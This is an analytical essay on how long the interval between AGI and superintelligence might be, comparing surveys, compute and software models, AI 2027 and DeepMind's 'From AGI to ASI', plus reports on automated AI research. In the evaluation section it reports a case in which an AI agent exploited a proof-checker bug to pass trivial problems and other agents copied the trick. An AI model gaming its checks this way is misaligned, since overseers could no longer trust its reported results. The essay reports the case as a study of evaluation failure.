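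The choice of scale matters less for singular growth than for exponential growth. Exponential growth becomes linear on a logarithmic scale, but singular growth remains singular, because the logarithm of a quantity that rises without limit also rises without limit. Some scales, however, produce infinities that mean very little. If an AI system's average time between errors on some type of task became infinite, that would only mean it had reached 100% reliability on that type of task. Ord warns that the same applies to the time horizon, a widely used measure from the research organization METR of how long a task AI systems can complete. A system with an infinite time horizon would be perfectly reliable at one kind of computer work, but it might still learn more slowly than a person.

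### Very fast and finite

Mathematically, AGI is very unlikely to lead to a singularity in the strict sense. If growth never diverges, the curve also has no point of singularity for AGI's arrival to coincide with.

None of this makes a rapid intelligence explosion less likely. If the minimum in the simple version of Solomonoff's model is one hour instead of three months, computing speed reaches some 33,000 times its starting level about an hour before the four years are up, then doubles every hour until something else stops it. This model has no singularity either. Kurzweil described this kind of change in the first chapter of *The Singularity Is Near*, where he wrote that growth rates would be "finite but so extreme" as to seem to rupture history.

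Growth doesn't need to be faster than exponential to be dangerous. Ord ends with a case in which AI makes research ten times faster without changing the shape of the growth curve. Each year would then bring a decade of progress at the human pace, and governments would have about five weeks to respond to changes that would otherwise have taken a year.

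## How long the interval between AGI and superintelligence might be

Kurzweil expects AI to reach human level in 2029 and to become superintelligent in the 2030s, an interval of roughly one to ten years. Chalmers's two steps could together take several decades. These figures are hard to compare because authors choose different start and end points. An interval that starts when a machine matches the median person will be longer than one that starts when a machine is better than any programmer, even if both authors expect the same future.

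### Bostrom's slow, moderate and fast takeoffs

Most of the vocabulary comes from Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. His "takeoff" begins at the "human baseline", when a machine matches the intellectual ability of a representative adult who has the information sources and technical aids of a developed country. The machine later equals all of present humanity combined. The takeoff ends at "strong superintelligence", which is vastly beyond that. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes, hours or days.

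Bostrom was mainly interested in what people could do during the interval. A takeoff lasting decades would give governments time to try a policy, see it fail and replace it. In a fast takeoff, only preparations made beforehand would help, because the transition might be complete before most people noticed it. A moderate takeoff would leave time to react, but little time to study the problem first.

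His starting point is close to the median-level AGI of Genewein and colleagues, but his endpoint is much further away than theirs, because they require a superintelligence to outdo tens of thousands of experts and he requires it to outdo everyone. If AI improved at a steady pace, their interval would end first.

A fast takeoff is difficult to reconcile with the generation times in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. A takeoff lasting days would have to come almost entirely from changes to the software around a model or from existing resources. Bostrom thought existing resources could make this possible, because there might already be many computers that better software could use immediately. Genewein and colleagues similarly estimate that an owner could run about twenty times as many artificial researchers within hours by taking computers off other work. But that increase would fall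 far short of strong superintelligence, and the owner could only continue until there were no more computers to reassign.

### What AI researchers have said

Müller and Bostrom (2025), in *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, report a survey from 2012 and 2013, so the answers are now mainly of historical interest. Their 170 respondents came from two conferences, a Greek AI association and a list of the most cited AI researchers. The survey defined "high-level machine intelligence" as a machine that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. Respondents estimated how long it would then take to reach machine intelligence that greatly surpasses every human in most professions. The median respondent gave a 10% chance that this would take two years or less and a 75% chance that it would take thirty years or less. The most cited researchers were more sceptical,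 with medians of 5% and 50%.

So the typical respondent expected a moderate or slow takeoff in Bostrom's terms, with most of the probability between two and thirty years. The question offered no date in between, so someone who expected superintelligence after three years could have given the same answers as someone who expected it after twenty-nine.

The research group AI Impacts has run a larger series of surveys since 2016. It sets a higher bar for "high-level machine intelligence", which exists when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The interval therefore starts later than Müller and Bostrom's, when machines have already passed the best human at everything. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* had 738 respondents, who had recently published at the machine-learning conferences NeurIPS and ICML. They gave a median 10% chance that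 machines would be vastly better than humans at all professions within two years of that point, and 60% within thirty years. They also gave a 20% chance within two years, and 80% within thirty, that AI would dramatically speed up technological progress worldwide, such as tenfold.

Oddly, respondents in 2022 did not predict shorter intervals than Müller and Bostrom's respondents had, even though the interval they were asked about started with much more capable machines. They gave the same 10% chance of superintelligence within two years and a lower chance within thirty. One explanation is that "vastly better at all professions" is a harder target than "greatly surpasses every human in most professions". Another is that people answer from a general sense of how fast AI will progress and pay little attention to the exact milestones.

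The later surveys give some support to the second explanation. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) used nearly identical questions, and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports answers from 2,778 researchers. Respondents also estimated when labour would be fully automated, meaning that machines could carry out every occupation better and more cheaply than people. They put this sixty-nine years after the point at which machines can do every task better and more cheaply, although it ought to follow closely.

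The fourth survey, which AI Impacts carried out in December 2024 and published in September 2026, found the same pattern. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, respondents gave even odds of high-level machine intelligence by 2042 and of all occupations being automatable by 2098. AI Impacts doesn't know why the gap is so large but thinks differences in definitions and wording contribute. If a change of wording can open a 56-year gap between two milestones that nearly coincide, the answers about superintelligence thirty years after human level deserve little weight as precise forecasts.

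The sample has problems too. AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations, received 2,052 replies and analysed 1,580. Portfolio adds that the survey probably underrepresents researchers at the leading AI companies, because these companies now publish less in the conferences and journals that AI Impacts sampled. Those researchers have the most experience of AI systems doing AI research, but they also have the strongest interest in believing that it works.

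In October 2026, the website Cybernews ran a small poll about the arrival of AGI and superintelligence. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian news report, says that 22.3% of the 103 researchers thought AGI already existed, defined as a system at least as good as a well-trained person at a wide range of intellectual tasks. Only 5.9% thought the same of superintelligence, defined as a system considerably better than the best experts. Most of those who believed AGI had arrived therefore did not think superintelligence had. The poll is too small to generalize to all researchers, but it shows that some of them think the interval has begun.

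Surveys of this sort record opinions without the reasoning behind them. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews with 25 leading researchers from AI companies and universities, who disagreed about the risks, the timing and even the possibility of an intelligence explosion. The paper's definition of the term could explain some of this disagreement. It requires each AI to produce the next one "faster and better than the last time", and says this results in exponential growth. But if each AI keeps improving on the last in both speed and quality, growth is faster than exponential, and a researcher could easily believe in exponential growth without believing in this faster kind.

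### Davidson's compute-based model

In 2023 Tom Davidson, then at the grant-making organization Open Philanthropy, estimated takeoff speed from the inputs to AI research. He mainly measured takeoff as the time from when AI could readily do 20% of the cognitive tasks in the economy, weighted by their economic value, to when it could do all of them. His median estimate was about three years, most of it before AGI. He thought the time from AGI to superintelligence would probably be less than a year, unless people deliberately slowed down.

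The first result depends mainly on how much more computing power it takes to train an AI that can do every task than one that can do a fifth of them. Davidson measures this in effective compute, which counts better algorithms as if they were extra hardware, and his central guess was a factor of ten thousand. Genewein and colleagues conservatively estimate that effective compute grows tenfold a year. At that pace, a ten-thousandfold increase would take about four years, a hundredfold increase two, and a millionfold increase six. AI that helps with the research would shorten these times. Nobody can measure the true factor until AI has reached both levels.

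His second interval is shorter than the first because AI takes over the tasks of AI research one after another, so research is already moving much faster by the time AI can do the last of them. The computers that trained the AGI can then also run a very large number of copies of it. In this model, much of the explosion that people imagine after AGI happens before it, while AI is still below human level in its weakest skill.

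The model's weak point is its assumption that enough effective compute produces any cognitive ability. Genewein and colleagues point out that raw search fails in nearly every realistic problem, including chess, where the gains came from searching more cleverly. The model allows for this in principle by counting better algorithms towards effective compute, but it treats them as a smooth multiplier. If AGI or superintelligence needs a particular idea that nobody has had yet, the wait for that idea could be longer than all the time the calculation accounts for.

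### Software alone

Davidson later moved to Forethought, a research organization in Oxford, and wrote two papers there in 2025 with different co-authors. The papers concern a software intelligence explosion, in which progress accelerates even though the number of chips stays fixed. Both count time from the point when AI can do all the work of AI research. The central quantity is the return to research, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. Progress accelerates if this number is above one.

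This return is related to the exponent in the growth equations and has the same threshold, but it is a different number. In Jones's equation, the return equals λ divided by β. When λ is 0.6 and β is 0.4, for example, the return is 1.5 and the exponent is 1.2.

In the second paper, Davidson and Tom Houlden used a median return of 1.2 and a range from 0.4 to 3.6. They thought it about 60% likely that full automation would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about 20% likely that it would compress more than ten years. These estimates concern the time taken to make a given amount of progress, regardless of what kind of system results. By Genewein and colleagues' estimate, three years of progress at the recent rate is about a thousandfold increase in effective compute. That might be enough to turn an automated researcher into a superintelligence, but this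 claim is separate from Davidson and Houlden's forecast.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* objects to how such models count researchers. If better software only multiplies the amount of artificial labour, then enough copies of a bad researcher can replace a good one. Karthik Tadepalli of the research group GovAI, who wrote the paper, points out that some number of first-year computer science students would then together do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's original GPT models. He finds this implausible, and it is hard to disagree.

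Tadepalli instead divides AI research into many tasks, which are complements, so doing more of one is a poor substitute for doing another. Capability is the share of the tasks that AI can do. Efficiency is how much work a unit of computing power does on those tasks. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit research output. With the value he uses for how well tasks substitute for one another, automating half of them could raise output to at most about six times what people produce alone, however efficient AI became. Automating nine-tenths would raise the ceiling to about 370 times. If only capability improves, the same computing power is spread over more tasks, so AI does less work on each.

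An explosion therefore requires returns above one on both capability and efficiency. Tadepalli estimates 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency. The capability figure relies on METR's time horizon, which has doubled every four to seven months, and on an assumption about how task lengths are distributed. The efficiency figure comes from published estimates of algorithmic progress. Both figures are very uncertain, with 95% intervals of 0.60 to 8.22 for capability and 0.45 to 2.52 for efficiency. An explosion occurred in 49% of his simulations.

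That is the probability that progress in the model accelerates without limit, however long that takes. At a return of 1.07, each doubling of accumulated research effort would in the long run raise the growth rate by only about 5%. At 2.52, the top of his range for efficiency, each doubling would almost triple the growth rate if capability kept up. Someone could therefore be certain that a software intelligence explosion was coming and still expect it to take a long time to become noticeable.

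The rate of efficiency progress accounts for 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, more than all the other inputs combined. An explosion occurred in none of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress, but in 85% of those in the fastest fifth. Published estimates of this rate differ by a factor of about ten.

The model also leaves out a constraint that could slow progress and growth that could speed it up. It covers only the computing power that runs artificial researchers, so a shortage of computing power for training and experiments can't slow progress in the model. And it holds the numbers of chips and human researchers constant, though both have been growing fast.

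### The AI 2027 takeoff forecast

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published a much more specific forecast in April 2025 as part of its scenario *AI 2027*. In the scenario, the interval is about nine months. It starts in March 2027 with a superhuman coder, an AI that can do the programming work of the best engineer at an AI company, only faster and more cheaply. Superhuman and then superintelligent AI researchers follow, and by December there is an AI far better than the best people at every cognitive task.

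A superhuman coder isn't an AGI, because it may be very bad at law or medicine and doesn't have to be good at choosing which experiments to run. But the AIs at the later stages can do everything an AGI can, so AGI arrives within the nine months, and the interval from AGI to superintelligence must be shorter than that.

To estimate the time between stages, the forecasters first guessed how long each step would take with human researchers alone, then divided by how much AI would have sped up the research by then. They guessed that humans alone would need about 19 years to get from a superhuman AI researcher to a superintelligent one, and about 95 more to reach general superintelligence. They expected AI to make progress 25 times as fast at the superhuman researcher stage, 250 times as fast at the superintelligent researcher stage and 2,000 times as fast at general superintelligence.

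The method is reasonable, but the result depends almost entirely on those multipliers. If the speed-up stayed at 25, the two steps would take more than four and a half years. If it stayed at 5, the forecasters' figure for a superhuman coder, they would take almost twenty-three. A sceptic can therefore get an answer thirty times as long without disputing any claim about how hard superintelligence is. The estimates of 19 and 95 years are also guesses, since nobody has done the research or knows how to build the machines it is meant to produce.

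In December 2025 the project replaced these separate guesses with a model in which progress depends on coding, computing power for experiments and "research taste", the skill of deciding which ideas are worth testing. After coding is automated, the speed of takeoff in the model depends heavily on how quickly AI's research taste improves. Research taste is probably the hardest of the three to measure.

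### "From AGI to ASI"

Google DeepMind's *From AGI to ASI*, published in June 2026 and since revised by Genewein and colleagues, is the longest recent treatment of the interval. It describes four routes from AGI to superintelligence and seven frictions that could slow or block them, but gives no figure for the length of the interval.

The first route is to keep scaling. Computing power per dollar has risen about 1.5-fold a year, spending on hardware about 2.5-fold and algorithmic efficiency about threefold. The product is 11.25, or roughly a tenfold annual increase in effective compute. Another decade at the tenfold rate would multiply effective compute by ten billion. It is much less clear how far abilities would improve as a result. They might grow only linearly, as chess ratings did, or exponentially, in proportion to effective compute.

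The second route is new algorithms or architectures, which the paper describes as close to impossible to forecast. The third is to organize many AGIs into a group more capable than any of its members, as a company is more capable than an employee. The members could exchange information much faster than people do. An AGI chief executive could more or less literally talk to every employee, and so would need fewer layers of management. It is unknown whether near-identical copies would gain as much from working together as people with different skills do.

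The growth figures allow a rough calculation for this route. Suppose the machines must do in one year what 30,000 experts would do in ten, which is 300,000 expert-years of work. If the owners of the first AGI can run a thousand copies, they need three hundred times as many. Reaching that number would take about two and a half years if effective compute grows tenfold a year, or about four years on a fixed budget if costs fall fourfold a year.

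But this calculation assumes that each copy works as well as an expert and that twice as many copies do twice as much work. The first assumption is generous to a median-level AGI, and Tadepalli's example of the students and Alec Radford counts against the second. The two and a half years are better read as the time until the number of copies is no longer the obstacle. Genewein and colleagues think that very large groups would probably be quantitatively superhuman, but leave open which problems such groups could solve.

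Recursive self-improvement is the fourth route, and the paper distinguishes three forms by analogy with human evolution. AI can improve the designs of AI systems, as genetic evolution improved the brain. It can produce data, proofs and tools that later systems reuse, as culture does for people. Or it can divide labour among specialists and use the resources saved to add more specialists. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, reached superhuman strength at chess, shogi and Go in the second way, by searching for good moves, learning from the results and then searching better, but its improvement levelled off. According to the paper, self-improvement from AGI onwards could also level off, or it could explode, and there is no precedent on which to base a forecast.

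The frictions that could slow progress from AGI to superintelligence would affect the interval very differently. The supply of high-quality human text is expected to run out later this decade, but simulations and AI-generated data may replace it. Investment could dry up if AI doesn't earn enough to pay for the next round of hardware. The present method of training large neural networks may turn out to be insufficient, but that might prevent AGI as well, in which case there would be no interval to measure.

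The paper is more optimistic than Thorstad about the growing difficulty of research. Chip research became eighteen times less productive, but the paper suggests that adding eighteen times as many artificial researchers might take only hours or weeks. This comparison is a bit too favourable, because the extra human researchers sustained about four decades of progress at a constant pace. An accelerating research programme would use up the easy discoveries sooner, and so would need the next eighteenfold increase sooner. As the paper acknowledges, its reply also covers only the thinking, and the experiments still have to be run.

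The "abstraction barrier" would probably lengthen the interval most. Current systems learn from concepts that people have already formed and put into words. A modern model trained on just as much text, but with only the scientific knowledge of the time before Newton, seems highly unlikely to reason its way to general relativity. If AI can't form new concepts like this, individual systems might stay near human level. If it can form them only by testing them against the physical world, the speed of chemical reactions and laboratory work would limit the takeoff. However, AI systems might not need revolutionary concepts to improve AI, which has advanced largely through many small changes.

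Evaluation is a less obvious and possibly more immediate problem. A self-improvement loop needs a test of whether each new system is better than the old one, and there is no practical test of general ability above human level. Without one, the loop may improve the score and not the system. In one case study, a group of AI agents had to prove increasingly difficult conjectures. One of them found a bug in the automatic proof checker that let it replace a problem with a trivial one, and the trick spread through the group, although some agents objected and tried to alert the organizers. Human checking would prevent some of this, but it would also limit the takeoff to the speed at which people can work.

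The last friction is a deliberate slowdown, through regulation or in response to an accident or public backlash. The paper considers this plausible but says competition between countries could override it.

Genewein and colleagues expect, with low confidence, that AI will either level off before AGI or progress relatively smoothly from AGI to a weak form of superintelligence. For AI to stop exactly at human level, several frictions would have to be hard barriers at once. An intelligence explosion could make the transition quite rapid. They conclude that the possibility of passing AGI and reaching superintelligence "within the next decade or two" can't easily be dismissed.

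They also suggest that transformation might come as a series of changes rather than a single step brought on by the introduction of AGI. Part of the reason is that today's AI abilities would keep getting cheaper even if the best systems stopped improving. This is convincing about society, but it doesn't establish how long takeoff would last. A laboratory might go from AGI to superintelligence in six months, and hospitals, courts and factories might then take thirty years to adapt.

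### Why the estimates differ

| Estimate | Clock starts | Clock stops | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom's categories | Machine matches a representative adult | Machine vastly exceeds all of humanity combined | Fast: minutes to days; moderate: months or years; slow: decades or centuries |
| Müller and Bostrom | Most professions, at the level of a typical human | Greatly surpasses every human in most professions | 10% within 2 years, 75% within 30 |
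| AI Impacts, 2022 survey | Every task better and more cheaply than people | Vastly better at all professions | 10% within 2 years, 60% within 30 |
| Davidson, before AGI | 20% of cognitive tasks | 100% of cognitive tasks | Median of about 3 years |
| Davidson, after AGI | 100% of cognitive tasks | Superintelligence | Probably under 1 year |
| Davidson and Houlden | AI does all AI research | More than 3 years' worth of progress | About 60% likely within 1 year |
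| *AI 2027* | Superhuman coder | Far better than the best people at every cognitive task | About 9 months |
| Genewein and colleagues | Median human level on most cognitive tasks | Outperforms large groups of experts | No figure |

Estimates of the interval differ partly because they use different milestones, for superintelligence as well as for AGI. Genewein and colleagues mention a stricter test for superintelligence than their own, under which a large group of people working with the machine would do no better than the machine alone. People using advanced AI could stay useful for a long time, so the interval might be years longer under this test than under theirs.

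Differences in definition don't fully explain the disagreement. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organization RAND, notes that people with similar training who work in the same organization and look at the same data often reach very different conclusions. The survey respondents and modellers here disagree mostly about what limits AI research. If the limit is the number and speed of good researchers, AGI removes it almost immediately, and the interval is months. If the limit is experiments, chips or testing new concepts against the physical world, AGI removes only part of it, and an interval of years or decades becomes more likely.

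The agreement among the short estimates is also weaker evidence than the table suggests. Davidson contributed to three of the rows, and *AI 2027* shares their assumption that automated researchers would multiply the pace of progress. If that assumption is wrong, all of these estimates are wrong. Sarma and colleagues call for independent researchers to challenge the assumptions of influential takeoff models, as happens with climate and economic models, and to compare the models' predictions with what happens.

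The forecasting site Metaculus has asked how many months will pass between the first AGI and the first superintelligence, but it can't score any answers until both exist. Researchers can test the inputs to such forecasts much sooner, especially how quickly efficiency improves and how much AI speeds up research.

Almost all of these estimates also assume that nobody chooses to wait. Davidson says so explicitly, and Tadepalli's equations have no term for such a decision. This assumption matters more for shorter forecasts. A nine-month pause would double the interval in *AI 2027* but hardly affect one of thirty years.

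## Whether a singularity could come before AGI or without it

Most estimates of the interval are measured from human-level AI, on the assumption that AGI comes first. This is partly true by definition, since a machine superintelligence would also count as AGI, and AI systems must therefore pass through human level to reach it. But the superhuman intelligence might not be a machine. AI might also start an intelligence explosion before it was general, or the explosion might stay within a few skills and never produce a general system.

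### Vinge's other routes

Vinge listed AI as one of four ways to create superhuman intelligence. Large computer networks, together with their users, might also "wake up" as a superhuman entity. Interfaces between people and computers might become so intimate that their users counted as superhumanly intelligent. Or biologists might find ways to improve the human brain.

He grouped the networks and interfaces as "intelligence amplification" and thought it very likely a much easier route than pure AI. Engineers could build on existing human minds without first working out what a mind is and then building a complete one in a machine. He thought that even in 1993 a person with a PhD and a good workstation could probably get top marks on any written intelligence test. Since then, AI has advanced enormously, while no interface has made anyone superhumanly intelligent.

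Vinge ranked the possibilities in an email discussion with Finney, Hanson and colleagues (September 1998), though he admitted that it was foolish to bet. A very sudden takeoff from networks of many small computers came first. The second possibility was that no singularity would happen, because people would never learn to manage the complexity of large software. Intelligence amplification tied for third with "Metaman", the idea that humanity and its machines are becoming a single global organism.

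Vinge expected Metaman to have a gentle takeoff, and recalled someone in the audience at a 1982 AI conference saying that it had happened centuries ago. Damien Sullivan, another participant in the discussion, argued similarly that companies produce things no single person fully understands, such as a Boeing 747, so the singularity had already happened as far as superhuman beings were concerned. A singularity did come before AGI if any organization that outdoes an individual counts as a superhuman intelligence, but that standard is loose enough to include the East India Company.

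| Route | Where the intelligence is | AGI under a broad definition? |
|---|---|---|
| AI | In a machine | Yes |
| Computer networks | In machines and their users | Only if the machines could do without the users |
| Human–computer interfaces | In a person connected to a machine | No |
| Biology | In a person | No |
| Emulated brains | In a computer running a copy of a person's brain | Yes, unless AI has to be designed |

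Interfaces and biology could therefore bring about a singularity in Vinge's sense, which requires only superhuman intelligence, without AGI. Biology would be slow. If each generation of enhanced people took twenty-five years to grow up and improve the next, four generations would take a century. Vinge agreed in 1998 that intelligence amplification might also develop slowly, though he thought it could be explosive once it happened. The merger with machines that Kurzweil predicts is a version of this route, but he expects AI to pass human level first and help build the interfaces.

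Enhanced people would presumably also be better than we are at building AI. They might reach a singularity before AGI, but it is hard to see what would then stop such vastly more intelligent people from building a machine as capable as the median person, other than a decision not to.

### Hanson's emulated brains

In *The Age of Em* (2016), the economist Robin Hanson describes an economy in which most workers are brain emulations, or "ems". To make one, engineers would scan a person's brain in fine detail, model how each type of brain cell responds to signals, and run the combined model on a computer. They wouldn't need to understand how the brain thinks. If the scan and the cell models were good enough, the emulation would behave like the original person, with the same skills and memories.

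Owners could then copy their best workers as often as they liked and run them faster than biological brains. Hanson suggests that such an economy might double about every month, which would make it about four thousand times larger after a year.

This growth comes mainly from copying rather than speed, because a factory that makes computers would in effect also make workers. In the 1998 discussion, Hanson had objected to the idea that faster processors by themselves speed up progress. Growth rates rose greatly over the hundred thousand years before the twentieth century, although human brains ran at the same speed throughout. Computers then became much faster over the twentieth century, but growth rates did not rise much.

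Vinge thought this route had a special virtue because it avoids most people's arguments that machine intelligence is impossible. But he said its most conservative form gives only weak superhumanity, which differs from human intelligence only in speed.

An emulation of an ordinary adult would perform at human level on most cognitive tasks from its first day, so it is an AGI under a broad definition. Chalmers also counts emulation as a way of getting human-level AI. Whether an AI must be something engineers designed is a dispute about the word "artificial". If it must, Hanson's economy would be a singularity without AGI. But AGI is important to the argument for a singularity because people can copy it and speed it up, and they could do both with an emulation.

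### AI that is good at AI research first

The specialist machine that set off an intelligence explosion before AGI existed was a hypothetical example, but there are good reasons to think AI research might be among the first jobs machines take over. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) list several in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*. The work is mostly digital and has many clear measures of success. Automating it would give a company a large advantage over its competitors. AI companies also have unmatched data on how their own researchers work. The paper's authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of neural networks, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark. They signed it in a personal capacity, according to InfoCom's *Ερευνητές προειδοποιούν ότι η πρόοδος στην AI μπορεί να ξεπεράσει την ανθρώπινη* (2026),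 a Greek news report.

Feedback also comes much faster in software than in chips, and AI agents can test a change to an AI system, see whether it helped and try again. Chan and colleagues contrast this with biology, where feedback from the real world may be slower, noisier and more expensive. AI could therefore use this loop to get better at AI research while lagging in other fields for some time.

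The main objection is that AI research takes many different skills. A researcher has to read the literature, notice an odd result, guess what caused it and decide which of fifty possible experiments deserves the available computing time. They also have to find out why the experiment failed and persuade colleagues to give up an idea they like. A machine that could do all of this, and pick up unfamiliar skills when a project needed them, could presumably do most other intellectual work too. On this view, fully automated AI research requires AGI, so the explosion starts with AGI.

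One reply is that the loop can speed up before machines do everything. In a May 2026 review of a risk report from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, METR (2026) objected that Anthropic's argument left out the possibility of substantial acceleration before full automation. The reply is sound, but the work that still needs people limits how much the loop can accelerate. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that as Claude wrote more of Anthropic's code, the time people needed to review it became the new constraint.

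The rest of the disagreement depends on how capable a machine must be to count as AGI. If it must match the median person at most cognitive tasks, the objection is probably right. A machine that could replace a laboratory's research staff would be far better than the median person at research. It would still not be an AGI if it fell below the median at a large share of other tasks, but that seems unlikely, because the companies' best models learn from text on nearly every subject and can already draft contracts and write programs.

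If AGI means beating people at every task, as in AI Impacts' definition of high-level machine intelligence, the order reverses. AI research is one of those tasks, so machines must master it by the time AGI arrives, and almost certainly earlier, because any of the tasks could be the last one they master. *AI 2027* assumes a similar order, in which a superhuman coder comes first.

### Drexler's specialized services

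In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer K. Eric Drexler questioned whether recursive improvement requires a single general system. He described AI research as a set of tasks, such as proposing a design, preparing data, training a model and testing it. A different specialized AI service could do each task. A better training service would produce better models for the other services, and a better testing service would find faults in those models sooner. The technology would improve recursively, although no service would redesign itself and people could still choose the goals.

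As companies automated more of this work, they could automate the development of new services. If a customer needed a system to translate a rare language or inspect bridges, the existing services would build it. Drexler calls the result "comprehensive AI services". Together, the services could eventually do every task an AGI could do, and learn new ones, without any single agent having all these abilities.

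Whether this would be a singularity without AGI depends on what counts as one AI system. No individual service would pass a test for AGI, but the whole collection would, just as a hospital can treat almost any illness although no single doctor there can. By the broad definition, AGI would still arrive, but gradually, as new services filled the remaining gaps, and there might be no particular day when it arrived.

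The weakness of Drexler's account is that somebody or something has to coordinate the services. If an unexpected test result means that the data, the design and the goal of the project all need to change, a system that understands all three has an advantage over three specialists. Companies have since found it worthwhile to train very general models, but they divide up the work much as Drexler described. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August 2026. So far the services look more like a large staff of generalists, each with a narrow assignment, than a collection of specialists.

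### What Anthropic and OpenAI report

In September 2026, Anthropic published the most detailed figures on automated AI research, in a prototype it calls the R&D Automation Index. The index uses a scale from the research organization Epoch AI. At AL0, the lowest level, AI plays no part in the work. At AL3, it collaborates and can do large portions of a task under close direction. At AL4, it "leads", completing most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. At AL5, it would find a problem, decide what to do about it, and develop, test and deploy the solution without human involvement.

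Anthropic says Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. AI collaborated or led in more than 90% of the work. Claude had not reached AL5 in any area Anthropic measured.

Anthropic derived these numbers from Slack messages and other internal records, which outsiders can't check. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges the lack of a standard method and the risk of using AI to evaluate work that AI did. Claude's share could also rise because cheap agents take on work that nobody would have paid a person to do, in which case people could still be doing as much of the important work as before.

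Even if the 26% is accurate, it doesn't mean that research is 26% faster. If the work that Claude led took no time and everything else took as long as before, research would go about 1.35 times as fast. This estimate is rough because Claude also speeds up work that it shares with people, and people need time to supervise it. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic said in its August risk report that AI made its research significantly faster, but that it didn't yet believe the work was going twice as fast as it would without AI.

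OpenAI claimed in *Research acceleration*, published in September 2026, that by its own measurements it had built an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that, under human direction, does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. InfoCom reports OpenAI's claim that about 70% of its researchers use four or more AI agents. The term "intern" seems accurate, because people still set the research priorities, and Help Net Security reported that month that over half of the agents' successful tasks lasting four to eight hours had needed human intervention. OpenAI aims to have a fully automated researcher by 2028.

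The published tests suggest that AI is much better at carrying out research than at judging what makes research good. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes CORE-Bench, a test in which a model has to reproduce the results of a published paper using the paper's code and data. AI systems managed this about 20% of the time in 2024 and had nearly solved the test fifteen months later, but the test doesn't require them to come up with a study themselves.

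Kirgis and colleagues tested more open-ended work in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026). They gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished papers for the NeurIPS conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A further run on one of the papers with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol went similarly. Two papers are far too few to give a failure rate, and researchers may be hard to please when someone else answers their question. Still, the agents failed where the objection from many skills would predict.

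Some evidence, however, suggests that research judgement improves along with models' other abilities and may not have to wait for AGI. Anthropic also compared its models' research decisions with those of human researchers. Its 2025 models did better half the time, and by April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview did better 64% of the time. This too is Anthropic's own result, and choosing a good next step in an existing project is easier than choosing the project.

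### Whether the loop sustains itself

AI can do a large share of AI research without causing an explosion. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask whether AI would produce what they call a self-sustaining acceleration, in which progress keeps accelerating even if the number of human researchers and the amount of computing power stop growing.

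Their calculation follows one trip around the loop. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. On past trends, tripling the efficiency of AI algorithms raises the score by about seven points. Algorithmic efficiency and research effort, in people and computing power, have both been tripling every year. To keep the loop going without outside help, those seven points therefore have to triple research effort, which means roughly 15% more effective research effort for each point. With less than that, each trip around the loop is weaker than the last.

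Claude Opus 4.8 scores sixteen points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. At that time, the benefit of AI to programmers was uncertain and possibly zero. Anthropic's engineers have since reported that Claude makes them about four times as productive, which is a compounded gain of 9% per point. To reach the threshold, the same sixteen points would have needed to make researchers more than nine times as productive.

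Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. METR's review of the February risk report gives reasons to distrust such surveys, including small samples, coarse questions and people's difficulty judging how much AI helps them. If the true gain was less than twofold, as Anthropic's August report suggests for research as a whole, the return is below 4.5% per point, less than a third of what the loop needs.

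The threshold is uncertain too. Cunningham and colleagues take the threefold growth in algorithmic efficiency from one published estimate, but they also cite an estimate of tenfold growth. With their other figures unchanged, tenfold growth would lower the threshold to about 7%, which a fourfold gain in productivity would exceed but a twofold gain would not. Research effort may also be growing faster than they assume. OpenAI says the share of its research computing power used to run coding agents rose a hundredfold in six months. If the same progress took more effort than they assumed, research would be less productive and the threshold would be higher.

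Their conclusion that the loop is not yet self-sustaining is reasonable, but it depends heavily on figures that only the companies could supply. They also expect the return per point to rise. Going from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than going from GPT-1 to GPT-2, and the figure for the latest models could be higher than the 9% average over eighteen months.

The technology writer Ramez Naam is more sceptical. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026), he reads OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. If he is right, the share of work that companies hand to AI has risen much faster than AI's ability to do the hardest parts of it. But flat scores on difficult tasks don't rule out faster research, because agents can save researchers a lot of time on easier work.

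Chan and colleagues agree that the gains have not reached the threshold, but say that newer systems are probably approaching it. They cite Cunningham and colleagues for this, so it is not independent confirmation. Their own argument is mainly about what would happen after full automation. They estimate that once AI matched expert researchers at about today's running costs, a leading company's computers could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands it employs.

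To gauge the effect, they cite estimates of between 1.2 and 1.9 for the return to research in three areas of AI. If the return stayed that high and nothing else got in the way, AI progress would become ten times as fast as it is now within about a year and a half.

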